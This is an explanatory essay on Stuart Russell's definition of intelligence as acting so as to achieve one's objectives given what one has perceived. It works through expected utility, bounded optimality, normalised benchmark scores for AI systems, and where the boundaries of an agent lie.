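# Stuart Russell's definition of intelligence and how to compare systems with it

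## What the definition says and where it comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds that a thing is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. The thing may be a person, a bacterium or a computer program. Intelligence is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on what the thing does rather than what it is made of. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. More than 1,300 universities have used it, so many AI researchers met the idea as students.

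### Russell's wordings

Russell has published several versions of the definition. The shortest is in *Defining Intelligence*, on the website Edge, where Russell (2017) called intelligence "the ability to act successfully". He added that thinking correctly and learning quickly matter because they help an agent choose actions that are likely to achieve its objectives. When Martin Ford asked him to define AI in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, Russell answered that an entity is intelligent to the extent that it "does the right thing".

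Russell gives the fullest version of his definition in chapter 2 of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. He writes that an entity is intelligent "to the extent that what it does is likely to ...", with the condition "given what it has perceived". In chapter 1, he writes that humans are intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve ...". A parallel sentence replaces "humans" with "machines" and "our" with "their". Russell used both sentences again in the first of his BBC Reith Lectures, broadcast on 1 December 2021.

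The chapter 2 sentence can be paraphrased as "the degree to which an agent can accomplish a task", but this loses a good deal. "Can accomplish" does not distinguish a plan that usually works from one that worked once. The paraphrase also omits perception, and so makes no allowance for things the agent had no way of knowing. Finally, people usually set tasks for one another, whereas Russell wrote of what the entity itself wants. He is not strict about this, however. Speaking to the World Economic Forum (2022), he described the goal of AI as actions that achieve "the objectives that we've set for the agent".

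### Catching a flight

Russell introduces most of the vocabulary with an everyday example. He is writing on a Sunday in Paris, and his flight to Rome leaves Charles de Gaulle Airport at 2:15 p.m. on Tuesday. The airport is about forty-five minutes from his house, and he plans to set out around 11:30.

In this example, Russell is the *agent*, which means anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. He points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the word does not imply acting on somebody else's behalf, and he applies it to robots, corporations, nations and thermostats as well as people. A *percept* is what an agent's senses or inputs deliver at one moment, such as the time on the kitchen clock or a radio report of a taxi strike. The *objective* is the outcome by which one judges the agent's success, in this case being on the plane when it leaves, preferably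 without having spent the night in the departure lounge. The *environment* consists of the states of the world around the agent and the rules by which actions change them, including the roads, the taxis and the closing time of the gate. A *task*, which Russell calls a "task environment", is an environment together with a measure of success in it.

The textbook defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving and acting, as quoted in the reader's notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*. Whether a thermostat is an agent therefore depends partly on whether describing it as one is useful. In the same chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig describe successful agents as "systems that can reasonably be called intelligent".

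### What "to the extent" and "can be expected" add

The phrase "to the extent that" makes intelligence a matter of degree, so we can ask how well a chess program does at chess without first settling whether it is really intelligent.

"Can be expected" takes more explaining. Russell's 11:30 plan might fail: there could be a huge traffic jam, or the taxi might break down. Leaving on Monday would be much safer, but it would mean a night at the airport. To compare such plans one needs their *expected value*, which is average success over the situations an agent may meet, weighted by their probability. In symbols, for an action *a* and evidence *e*,

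EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *e*) × V(*a*, *s*)

where *s* runs over the possible situations, P(*s* | *e*) is the probability of each one given the evidence, and V(*a*, *s*) is how good the result of the action would be in it. Suppose that catching the flight is worth 100 points and that waiting costs some. The numbers below are invented.

| Departure | Chance of catching the flight | Cost of waiting | Expected value |
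|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 12:45 | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Tuesday, 11:30 | 95% | 5 | 90 |
| Monday | 99.9% | 40 | 59.9 |

The plan most likely to succeed is not the best plan, because the extra certainty isn't worth what the traveller gives up for it. Now suppose that a traveller leaves at 12:45 and finds the roads empty. She catches the same plane as the traveller who left at 11:30, but her choice was still worth only 50, because leaving that late would make her miss the plane half the time. Her success was partly luck, so it does not count in full. Likewise, the choice to leave at 11:30 was still worth 90 even if the taxi breaks down.

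All these chances depend on what the traveller has perceived. If the radio has announced a strike, the chance for 11:30 falls and a train may be the better choice. If the strike comes without warning, missing the flight does not show that the traveller chose stupidly. This does not excuse all ignorance. A man who crosses a busy road without looking acts unintelligently even if he has perceived no truck, because he could have looked, and crossing without looking has a very low expected value.

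### From Aristotle to AI

Little of this was new with Russell, who traces the idea to a passage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* where Aristotle writes that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". A doctor, for example, takes healing as given and looks for the means to achieve it "easily and best". Russell's definition keeps the fixed end and the search for the best means, but Aristotle left out uncertainty. Russell remarks that buying a lottery ticket, winning a million dollars and then buying a house is an easy way to get a house, but it is unlikely to work.

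The mathematics of gambling filled the gap. By Russell's dates, Gerolamo Cardano worked out a theory of probability for dice games in the 1560s, and the French theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld proposed in 1662 that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. For example, a 20 percent chance of $10 is worth $2 on average and a 5 percent chance of $100 is worth $5, so a person who keeps choosing the second will end up richer.

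In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that a gamble should be judged by its average *utility* rather than the average amount of money it pays. Utility is the worth of an outcome to a particular person, and it grows more slowly than the sum of money. Russell illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10 million and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble is worth a dollar more on average, but he expects most of his readers to refuse it. When he asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would make them give up a sure $10 million, they said around 50 percent. At those odds the gamble has fifty times the expected dollar value of the sure $10 million but the same expected utility for them.

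In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from a few axioms, or rules that a rational person's preferences should obey. One of them is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys the rules chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The "as if" matters for Russell's purposes because an observer who sees only consistent choices can describe the chooser as pursuing an objective without examining how the chooser works internally.

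AI began with a narrower idea of intelligence. John McCarthy, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth summer programme that counts as the field's official beginning, wanted programs to reason in formal logic from what they knew to what they should do. He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", as quoted in the reader's notes *sutton2020john*. As Russell described the logical approach, an intelligent agent was one that produced a plan guaranteed to reach a stated goal. No plan for catching the Rome flight meets that standard, since none is certain to work, and the goal alone gives no reason to prefer the 11:30 taxi to the night in the lounge. AI researchers began to take uncertainty seriously only in the 1980s, largely through the work of Judea Pearl and others on Bayesian networks, a way of calculating with many linked probabilities. Maximising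 expected utility then proved too hard to compute even in chess, so Russell prefers "bounded optimality", which means running the best program that a limited machine can run.

### Was it "widely accepted" in the 1950s?

In the Reith Lecture, Russell said that AI had borrowed a definition of human intelligence that was "widely accepted" in the 1950s. Willard McCarty, professor emeritus at King's College London and editor of the online discussion group Humanist, wrote to the group about this on the day of the lecture. In his message, *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, McCarty (2021) pointed out that Russell gave no source for the definition and asked whether anyone recognised it. Members replied over the next two days with objections and jokes, but nobody named a source.

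The claim is probably too strong. The Dartmouth proposal, which Russell quotes in *Human Compatible*, does not define intelligence by objectives. Its aim was to make a machine "simulate" the features of intelligence, and it lists language, abstraction and the kinds of problem "now reserved for humans". There is also little sign of agreement outside AI. The web page *Definitions of Intelligence* quotes the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that there seem to be almost as many definitions as experts, though it also argues that many of them mean the same thing in different words.

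Russell's other accounts are more cautious. He told Ford that the definition is "now quite widely accepted", which is a claim about the present. In *If We Succeed*, published in *Daedalus*, Russell (2022) wrote that some early AI researchers aimed to emulate human cognition, but that the notion of rationality "won out". By the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians and economists did widely accept the theory of utility, which they used to explain choices. If Russell had this theory in mind, the history is sound, but it is a history of rational choice and not of the word "intelligence".

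McCarty's deeper complaint was that the definition excludes "a great many kinds of intelligence many of us treasure". He thought that an idea of intelligence suited to machines was now redefining human intelligence, whereas Russell said that the human idea came first. The dates mostly support Russell, since Arnauld and Bernoulli were writing about people long before AI existed. But McCarty was right that Aristotle's passage is about practical wisdom, and treating practical wisdom as the whole of intelligence requires a further argument. Russell's argument is that perceiving, thinking, learning and inventing all help people to act successfully. That is true, but it doesn't show that these abilities have no other value.

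Henry Schaffer (2021), replying under the same subject line, asked whether his drill press is intelligent, since it is a machine whose action, rotating a bit, can be expected to make a hole in a piece of wood. This is a fair objection to the wording of the Reith Lecture. It is much weaker against the chapter 2 wording, because a drill press perceives nothing and turns in the same way whatever is under the bit. In Rovira and Lana (2021), James Rovira objected that machines have only the objectives people give them, and Maurizio Lana recalled the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that a dishwasher may clean dishes better than a person does and needs no intelligence to do it. A dishwasher that checks how dirty the water is would be a harder case than the drill press. Russell counts thermostats as agents, so he would presumably have to grant such a dishwasher a very small amount of intelligence.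 Readers who find that absurd probably use "intelligence" to mean something that happens inside a system.

### What Russell leaves out on purpose

Russell deliberately defines intelligence without reference to a system's internal workings. He argues in *Human Compatible* that an action can be rational without being calculated. Blinking when a finger comes at the eye is rational, though it involves no calculation. A cyclist without brakes who must hit one of two walls will choose to hit one at ten miles per hour rather than the other at twenty, also without calculating. Russell calls maximising expected utility "a purely external description" of such behaviour. He leaves it to AI research to find out whether acting well requires logical reasoning, planning, wit or imagination. He also leaves consciousness out of the definition, because he thinks no behaviour requires it.

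Russell also writes that the definition of intelligence does not lie in IQ tests, which rank people against other people, "or even in Turing tests", in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. "We're not aiming to copy humans," he said in 2017. He thinks much of what people do is an accident of evolution and sees no reason to assume that the human brain is the best possible arrangement.

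Other AI researchers define intelligence in nearly the same way. The section *What is Artificial Intelligence?* in another textbook states that "an agent is judged solely by how it acts", but also allows for the agent's "perceptual and computational limitations". Of these two limitations, Russell's one-sentence definitions mention at most perception. They also lack McCarthy's restriction to the "computational part" of success. Taken literally, they therefore make a traveller who can afford a helicopter, and so catches more flights than Russell does in his taxi, more intelligent at catching flights, even if she has thought less about it.

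## Stating the task and computing a score

To compare Russell in his taxi with a traveller who can afford a helicopter, we have to specify which trip they are making, what they can find out along the way and how bad it is to miss the plane. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian, gives a notation for doing this. They wanted to prove that certain simple programs are the best that their machines can run, but the notation covers any agent and lets us compute a score from Russell's definition.

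### From behaviour to a number

The *agent function* *f* is a complete list of what an agent would do. For every history of percepts that the agent might have received so far, it gives one action:

*f*: percept histories → actions

Doing nothing counts as an action, so *f* also covers the moments when an agent is still thinking. *f* lists what a traveller would do in each case, even though no traveller carries such a list in her head.

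The environment *E* consists of a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and two rules. One rule determines which state follows when the agent takes a given action, and the other determines what the agent perceives in each state. An agent function *f* and an environment *E* together produce a single history of the world. The starting state gives a percept, *f* gives an action, the action leads to the next state, and so on. Russell and Subramanian write this history as effects(*f*, *E*).

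The utility function *U* then gives each possible history a number. It stands outside the agent. It expresses the problem that the designer wants solved, and the agent need not contain any trace of it. A mail-sorting machine, for instance, can sort well without representing the idea of a delivered letter. The agent's score is the number that belongs to the history it brings about:

V(*f*, *E*) = U(effects(*f*, *E*))

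Each environment in this notation is deterministic, so a day with a traffic jam and a day without one are two environments. A designer who doesn't know which of them the agent will meet gives each a probability *p*(*E*) and takes the average over the whole set **E**:

V(*f*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × V(*f*, *E*)

This is the expected value from the flight example, applied to a whole way of behaving instead of a single choice of departure time.

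The trip to Rome shows what each part contributes. Suppose taxis run normally on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth there is a strike, which the radio announces. Catching the flight is worth 100 points, missing it is worth 0, and going by train subtracts 10 points for the trouble. These numbers are also invented.

| Traveller | Normal day (90%) | Strike (10%) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes a taxi | 100 | 0 | 90 |
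| Always takes the train | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Listens to the radio, then chooses | 100 | 90 | 99 |

Without the probabilities, we could not rank the first two travellers. They tie only because strikes happen one day in ten; if strikes were rarer, the taxi would score higher, and if they were more common, the train would. Without *U*, we could describe an outcome, such as catching the plane after a crowded train ride, but could not weigh the crowding against the risk of missing the flight. The rule for percepts also matters, because if the radio did not report strikes, the third traveller would take a taxi every day and score 90. If we had only a record of one normal day instead of the agent functions, the first and third travellers would look identical, because they differ in what they would do on a strike day.

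A fair comparison therefore has to hold the task fixed. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, argue that if the task or the environment varies, nobody can reliably attribute a difference in results to the agents. They add that a task description that omits time and energy in effect assumes the agent has an infinite supply of both. They doubt that all AI systems could ever take the same tests and would like a theory that relates results on different tasks, but they offer only a sketch of one.

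For language models, the list of things to specify has grown. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a success rate by the model, the procedure for using it, the tasks, the information available, the environment, the software around the model and the budget. They treat the result as a property of that whole configuration rather than of the model. Their data support this view. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved 91 of 100 programming problems when it answered once. It solved 97 when it wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public examples, and 69 when it wrote three and picked one by its own judgement. Across five models, the last procedure scored on average 8.6 percentage points lower than answering once. Much of the loss came from a rule that nothing was submitted when the model failed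 to name a choice. When Yang and colleagues rescored the same programs with a rule that submits the first available one in such cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points.

### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the calculation with an agent that has three procedures for making the same decision. Each procedure has a run time and a quality, which is the average reward for acting on its answer immediately. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second 0.5 and 5 seconds, and the third 0.7 and 7 seconds. An answer that comes after the deadline is worth nothing. The agent can also run all three in sequence and act on the best answer it has when the deadline arrives.

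| Program | Deadline at 3 s | At 6 s | At 10 s | At random, 0 to 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First procedure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Second procedure | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third procedure | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| All three in sequence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a deadline of 3 seconds, no program does better than the first procedure. The second procedure is best with 6 seconds, and the third with 10. The last column assumes that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The first procedure then finishes in time with probability 0.8 and scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The second finishes in time with probability 0.5 and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The third finishes in time with probability 0.3 and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the sequence, the first procedure finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7, but the third would need until 14, so it never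 finishes. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the sequence scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

So which procedure is best depends on the task. The third always gives the best answers, yet it comes first in only one column. Small changes in the task can move it up or down. If the deadline could fall anywhere in the first 20 seconds, the third procedure would beat the second by 0.455 to 0.375. If there were no deadline but each second lost the agent 0.05 points, as when a taxi is waiting outside, the third would win with 0.35. If each second lost it more than 0.1 points, all three would score below zero, and an agent that gets zero for doing nothing would do better not to think at all.

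The sequence only ties with the second procedure here, but Russell and Subramanian found an advantage for sequences in a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. It could choose from forty neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as the letters arrived more irregularly, because a sequence has nearly always produced some answer before the next letter comes.

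Language models show the same pattern. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had models play three video games that keep moving while the model thinks. They measured time in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time. When they cut the time per game step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05, where 1 is the highest score. An agent that reacted quickly scored about the same under time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. A third agent ran a fast model and a slow one side by side, and its score fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and to 0.50 in the harder games.

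*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows a deadline changing the ranking of models that people use. The task is to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory, where a sample is automatically rejected if the answer is late. The score is the average gain over always rejecting. With 2.1 seconds per decision, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its fast mode scored 0.284, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 0.047 because most of its answers came too late. Opus scored 0.454 when its late answers were also counted. With 4 seconds or more per decision, the best configuration was Opus with faster output, at twice the price per token.

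Barazandeh and colleagues also show that an evaluator can compute the wrong score from the right measurements. Suppose that a model's answers are worth 0.2 on average and that half of them arrive in time. Multiplying these gives 0.1. But the model may be slowest on the decisions where thinking helps most, so that the answers that arrive in time are worth 0.05 each and the late ones 0.35. Only the answers that arrive in time count, so the correct score is half of 0.05, or 0.025. In a test of 1,200 decisions with the thinking mode of Claude Haiku 5.5, multiplication predicted 0.047, but the actual score was 0.023. V avoids this error because *U* scores whole histories, so it takes each answer's quality and arrival time into account together.

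### Four standards of rationality

V measures how well an agent does, but not how much better it could have done. Measuring that requires a definition of the best possible behaviour. Russell and Subramanian discuss four candidate definitions, and a chess example shows how they differ. In this example, the task is to win as many points as possible in timed tournament games against human grandmasters, and the machine is an ordinary personal computer.

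*Perfect rationality* means choosing, at every moment, the action with the highest expected utility given the percepts so far. An agent function is perfectly rational if no other agent function has a higher V. This definition ignores the limits of the machine. Working out the best move takes far longer than the clock allows, so no program on the computer can play this way. In 2017 Russell called perfect rationality a "nonstarter" as an aim for AI, since the real world is vastly bigger than a chessboard and nobody knows all its rules. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed a similar difficulty in the 1960s, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must first compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

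A program has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started computing, however long that takes. Much AI research aimed at this, in the hope of making the programs faster later. A calculatively rational chess program eventually finds the right move, but Russell and Subramanian suggest that this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time first.

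*Metalevel rationality* treats thinking as an action that takes time. The program chooses which computations to carry out, such as which lines of play to examine, to get the best result after accounting for the time they take. The mathematician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. People do something like this without effort. Russell points out that a chess player does not work out how she would win after a stupid reply, because her opponent is unlikely to make one. Simple approximations of metalevel rationality have worked well in chess programs, but its full form has the same defect as perfect rationality, because choosing the best computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

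*Bounded optimality* applies to programs instead of actions or computations. Let *M* be the *architecture*, the machine or body that runs an agent's program, with its limits of speed and memory. Let V(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the score of the behaviour that results when *M* runs the program *l*. The bounded-optimal program is then

*l*ₒₚₜ = the program *l*, among all those that *M* can run, with the highest V(*l*, *M*, **E**)

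If the computer has 8 megabytes of memory, it can hold any one of 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess. Because the number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected result under tournament conditions.

Russell chose this standard because some program always meets it. He argues that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a limited system, because it leads to the question of what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do, and he thinks this question has no answer. One can still ask which program would do best on average in the situations the agent will meet. He also reports that many researchers now reinterpret human irrationality as the occasional mistakes of a program that suits the brain's hardware well.

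In 1955, before bounded optimality was defined, the economist Herbert Simon wanted to replace "economic man" with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power of real organisms. He worked mostly on agents that search until they find an option that is good enough, judged by a threshold set beforehand. A bounded-optimal program may also stop early, but only where that gives the highest average score.

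Knowing that a best program exists does not help anyone find it. Russell and Subramanian say they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their computer. They can prove optimality only for much simpler agents, such as those that run a few ready-made procedures in a fixed order. The bounded-optimal program is still unknown for nearly every task people care about. But we can estimate V without it, for example by letting a chess program play enough games.

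### The price of a machine-dependent standard

Bounded optimality also doesn't imply a high degree of intelligence. The best chess program that a cheap chip can run is bounded-optimal, but it may still lose every game to a mediocre program on a supercomputer. Measured by V, the supercomputer is the more intelligent chess player, although the program on the chip makes better use of its hardware. Readers who felt that the helicopter should not make its passenger more intelligent probably want to compare how well systems use equal resources.

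Another drawback is that a result about one machine may not hold for another. Zhang (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*. A program reads a text that arrives in pieces over four seconds, receives a question about it at the end, and has half a second to answer. It can index the whole text as it arrives, which takes 3.25 seconds of processor time and always produces a correct answer by the deadline. Or it can guess the question in advance, which takes at most 2.75 seconds and succeeds whenever the guess is right, say 60 percent of the time. With 3.5 seconds of processor time available, indexing scores 1 and guessing 0.6, but with only 2.75 seconds the program can't finish the index, so guessing scores higher.

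To get away from such details, Russell and Subramanian borrowed an idea from the theory of algorithms, where a method for sorting lists counts as better if its running time grows more slowly as the lists get longer, and nobody minds a constant factor. A program *l* is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some constant *k* such that *l*, on a machine *k* times faster, does at least as well as any rival program *l*′ on the original machine. It has to do so in all environments above a certain level of complexity. In symbols, for every rival and every complexity *n* above that level,

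V\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ V\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**)

where V\* is the program's worst score in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the faster machine. There is a parallel version for memory. A program that passes is "basically along the right lines", as they put it, and only needs better hardware.

The benefit is a program that does not depend on the details of the task's timing. In the example of the three procedures, Russell and Subramanian build a universal program by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds one after another. These are, in order, to do nothing, to run the first procedure, to run the first again and to run the third. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every possible deadline, it does at least as well as the best program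 for that deadline on the slower machine, without being given the deadline in advance.

But allowing a machine four times as fast is a large concession. Two chess programs may both be asymptotically bounded-optimal and still get very different results on the computer actually being used. The worst-case standard also needs tasks that can grow without limit, such as planning a route through more and more cities, and ordinary chess has a fixed board of sixty-four squares. The standard is useful for a theory of program design, but V on a stated machine is more informative for ranking two particular systems.

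### Normalised scores

V comes in whatever units *U* has, such as points, dollars or letters per minute. A score of 80 letters per minute means little to a reader who does not know how fast anyone else sorts letters. Researchers therefore often place a result between a baseline, which counts as 0, and a reference performance, which counts as 1:

normalised score = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

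*AgentHPOBench* (2026) uses this formula to score how well language-model agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs. An agent gets a negative score if its settings are worse than the initial ones.

The result of a comparison can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose machine A sorts 80 letters a minute and machine B sorts 110. The baseline is the old machine they are to replace, which sorts 20. A volunteer on her first day sorts 50, and an experienced clerk sorts 120.

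| Reference | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer (50) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Clerk (120) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Both machines are superhuman compared with the volunteer, but neither is compared with the clerk. The choice of baseline also affects the ratio between their scores. If the old machine had sorted 70 letters a minute, the scores against the clerk would be 0.2 and 0.8, and B would look four times as good as A instead of one and a half times. On a single task, no choice of baseline and reference can put A ahead of B, provided that the reference beats the baseline. But whether a system counts as "superhuman" or "four times as good" does depend on that choice, and when scores are averaged over several tasks, so can the order of the systems.

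This has happened with Atari video games, on which researchers have tested learning programs since the early 2010s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) reports each score divided by that of a program that presses buttons at random. In the game Freeway the random program scores close to zero, so learning programs with 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids no learning program got above 1. Later work mostly set random play at 0 and a human player at 1, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) does with professional game testers. Scores on this scale depend greatly on which human is chosen. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the median human world record at about 4,400 percent on the usual scale, where the standard human player is at 100 percent. Rainbow, a well-known learning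 program, had a median of 200 percent, which is above the standard player but far below the median record.

A world record may not be the right reference either, since hardly anyone can match it. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, the designers tested ten members of the public on each puzzle environment. They ranked the people who completed a level by how few actions they used and took someone near the middle as the reference, for example the third of five. This keeps one brilliant or lucky player from setting the standard. But the ranking excludes people who failed the level, so the reference is a typical successful player, who may be better than a typical person.

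References also change over time. The developers of the AI model Beam replaced their upper reference with stronger models as the work went on, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They warn that combined scores are directly comparable only if they are computed with the same references. A system that scores 0.8 in the spring and 0.7 in the autumn may therefore have improved.

When the reference is a model answer instead of a level of performance, it can determine what counts as success. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) includes a problem about whether momentum exists in tennis. Ten of eleven prize-winning human papers concluded that it does, and one concluded that it does not. The benchmark's designers had reproduced that one paper as their single standard. With all eleven papers as references, a model scores 0.909 if it agrees with the majority and 0.091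 if it agrees with the single paper. With only the single paper as the reference, the correct answer would have been that momentum does not exist.

The least arbitrary reference is the best achievable score. Barazandeh and colleagues could calculate it because they had built their laboratory tasks with known probabilities. It was 0.476, and always rejecting the sample gives a natural baseline of 0. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and the best achievable score is 1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode scored 0.60 with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.10. Opus scored 0.95 when lateness did not count. Nobody knows the best achievable score for tournament chess on a given computer or for running a real laboratory, so the reference for those tasks has to be a person or another program.

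## Deciding what the agent is and what it is trying to do

Before using V(*f*, *E*) to rank two systems, we have to decide what the agent is and what it is trying to do, and either decision can reverse the ranking. The first sets the boundary between the agent function *f* and the environment *E*, and the second selects the utility function *U*.

### Where the agent ends

Suppose that two students take a mathematics exam without a calculator, and then take a similar one with a calculator. The marks are invented.

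| Student | Without a calculator | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 90 |
| Ben | 80 | 85 |

Ben is better at arithmetic, while Anna is better at working out what to calculate. If the agent is a student alone, Ben does better on this exam, and if it is a student with a calculator, Anna does. Both results are informative, but it would be misleading to give only Anna a calculator and announce that she had beaten Ben by 90 to 80.

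Language models give an evaluator more choice about what to count as the agent. A model's *weights*, the numbers it acquired in training, do nothing until software runs them on a chip and turns their output into text. Developers may also connect the model to a search engine, give it an hour to check its answers, or have several copies divide the work between them. The evaluator can treat any of these arrangements as the agent. The choice matters because in the programming tests by Yang and colleagues, the same model got very different scores under different procedures.

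Groups can be agents too. An ant colony exploits food sources far better than a single ant could, and companies make computers that no single person fully understands. The textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* therefore calls human society "arguably the most intelligent agent known". But groups also use more resources than any single member. If ten copies of a model beat one copy, we learn little about teamwork until we know how one copy does with ten times the computing time.

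Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that an agent by itself is never intelligent. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, meaning a tendency that shows under the right conditions. They attribute a disposition to the smallest system that would actually show it. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together but not separately, so the disposition belongs to the whole circuit.

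Barack and Jaegle apply the same test to three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto has to walk from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan. He takes wrong turns, but the regular street grid limits how lost he can get, and he eventually arrives. Notto carries a notebook that helps him remember the way, so he gets around much more efficiently. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods, where there is no street grid, and can't find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan, or to Notto together with his notebook and the city, and not to the men alone.

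Otto also needs oxygen, but it would be strange to call the air part of the intelligent system. Barack and Jaegle reply that he needs oxygen for every kind of task, from tennis to mathematics, whereas the street grid helps specifically with navigation. They count something as part of the system only if its help is task-specific. This rule would also exclude Otto himself, since he is present for every task he does, and they avoid that result only by assuming from the start that Otto is the agent.

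The argument doesn't show that the city is part of what is intelligent. Barack and Jaegle accept that Otto would navigate if someone put him in Manhattan. We can call this a disposition of Otto's and treat the street grid as a condition for showing it, just as a glass breaks only when something like a hammer hits it, but the hammer isn't part of the glass. The choice of description makes little difference to scoring, because the same things happen wherever we draw the line between *f* and *E*.

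Their claim that intelligence is "incommensurable" across contexts matters more. They imagine Fred, a Stone Age toolmaker who has spent years learning to make the best axes of his time, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George's tools are far better than Fred's, even when George isn't paying attention. Fred might not have done better than George if he had grown up in George's world, though it is tempting to call him more intelligent. He owed his success partly to skilled hands and a willingness to submit to a master for years, and these might be worth little in the year 3000.

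Bodies raise the same difficulty, because on a simple reading of Russell's definition, a stronger person is more intelligent at moving pianos. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid this in their formal definition of intelligence by counting the body as part of the environment. The agent only sends instructions to the body, so two people with different muscles are in different environments, and comparing them fairly means considering how well each would do with the same body. The helicopter is also part of the environment, so it no longer makes its passenger more intelligent at catching flights.

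But imaginary swaps of this kind can be unfair. A gymnast's brain has learned to control a gymnast's body and would probably do badly at first with any other, just as Fred would struggle on his first day in George's factory, so the evaluator has to specify how long the agent gets to adapt.

Comparison is still possible. Barack and Jaegle allow us to compare Otto with and without his notebook, once we have fixed the tasks, the context and the measure of success. Where to draw the agent's boundary depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems should score each with everything it would use on the ward. A researcher asking which of two models is better should give both the same tools, time and software.

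### Does a thermostat have a goal?

McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open what it means to have a goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, proposed an answer in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020). He wrote that a system achieves goals if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as Matuschak's notes *Rich Sutton* explain. On this view, whether a thing has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it.

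The standard example is a thermostat. Someone living in the house does best to think of it as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, since they can then predict that the heating will come on after somebody opens a window. A technician repairing it does better to think about its switches and wires.

Critics object that this counts too many things as intelligent. If a thermostat has a goal, then a reliable one is intelligent by Russell's definition and may even get a nearly perfect score. The simplest reply is to accept this, treat intelligence as a matter of degree, and place the thermostat near the bottom of the scale. It measures one thing and chooses between two actions, so even a perfect score on its task shows very little intelligence, and it would score zero on a task such as catching a flight.

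Stones should not be on the scale, and Barack and Jaegle exclude them by requiring some minimal potential for the task. They point out that a rock is not an extremely bad tennis player. Sutton's test gives the same result. Saying that a stone wants to lie still predicts nothing that its weight doesn't already explain, and the stone doesn't return to its place when someone kicks it. A marble in a bowl is a harder case because it does return to the bottom, but gravity explains this just as briefly as a goal would.

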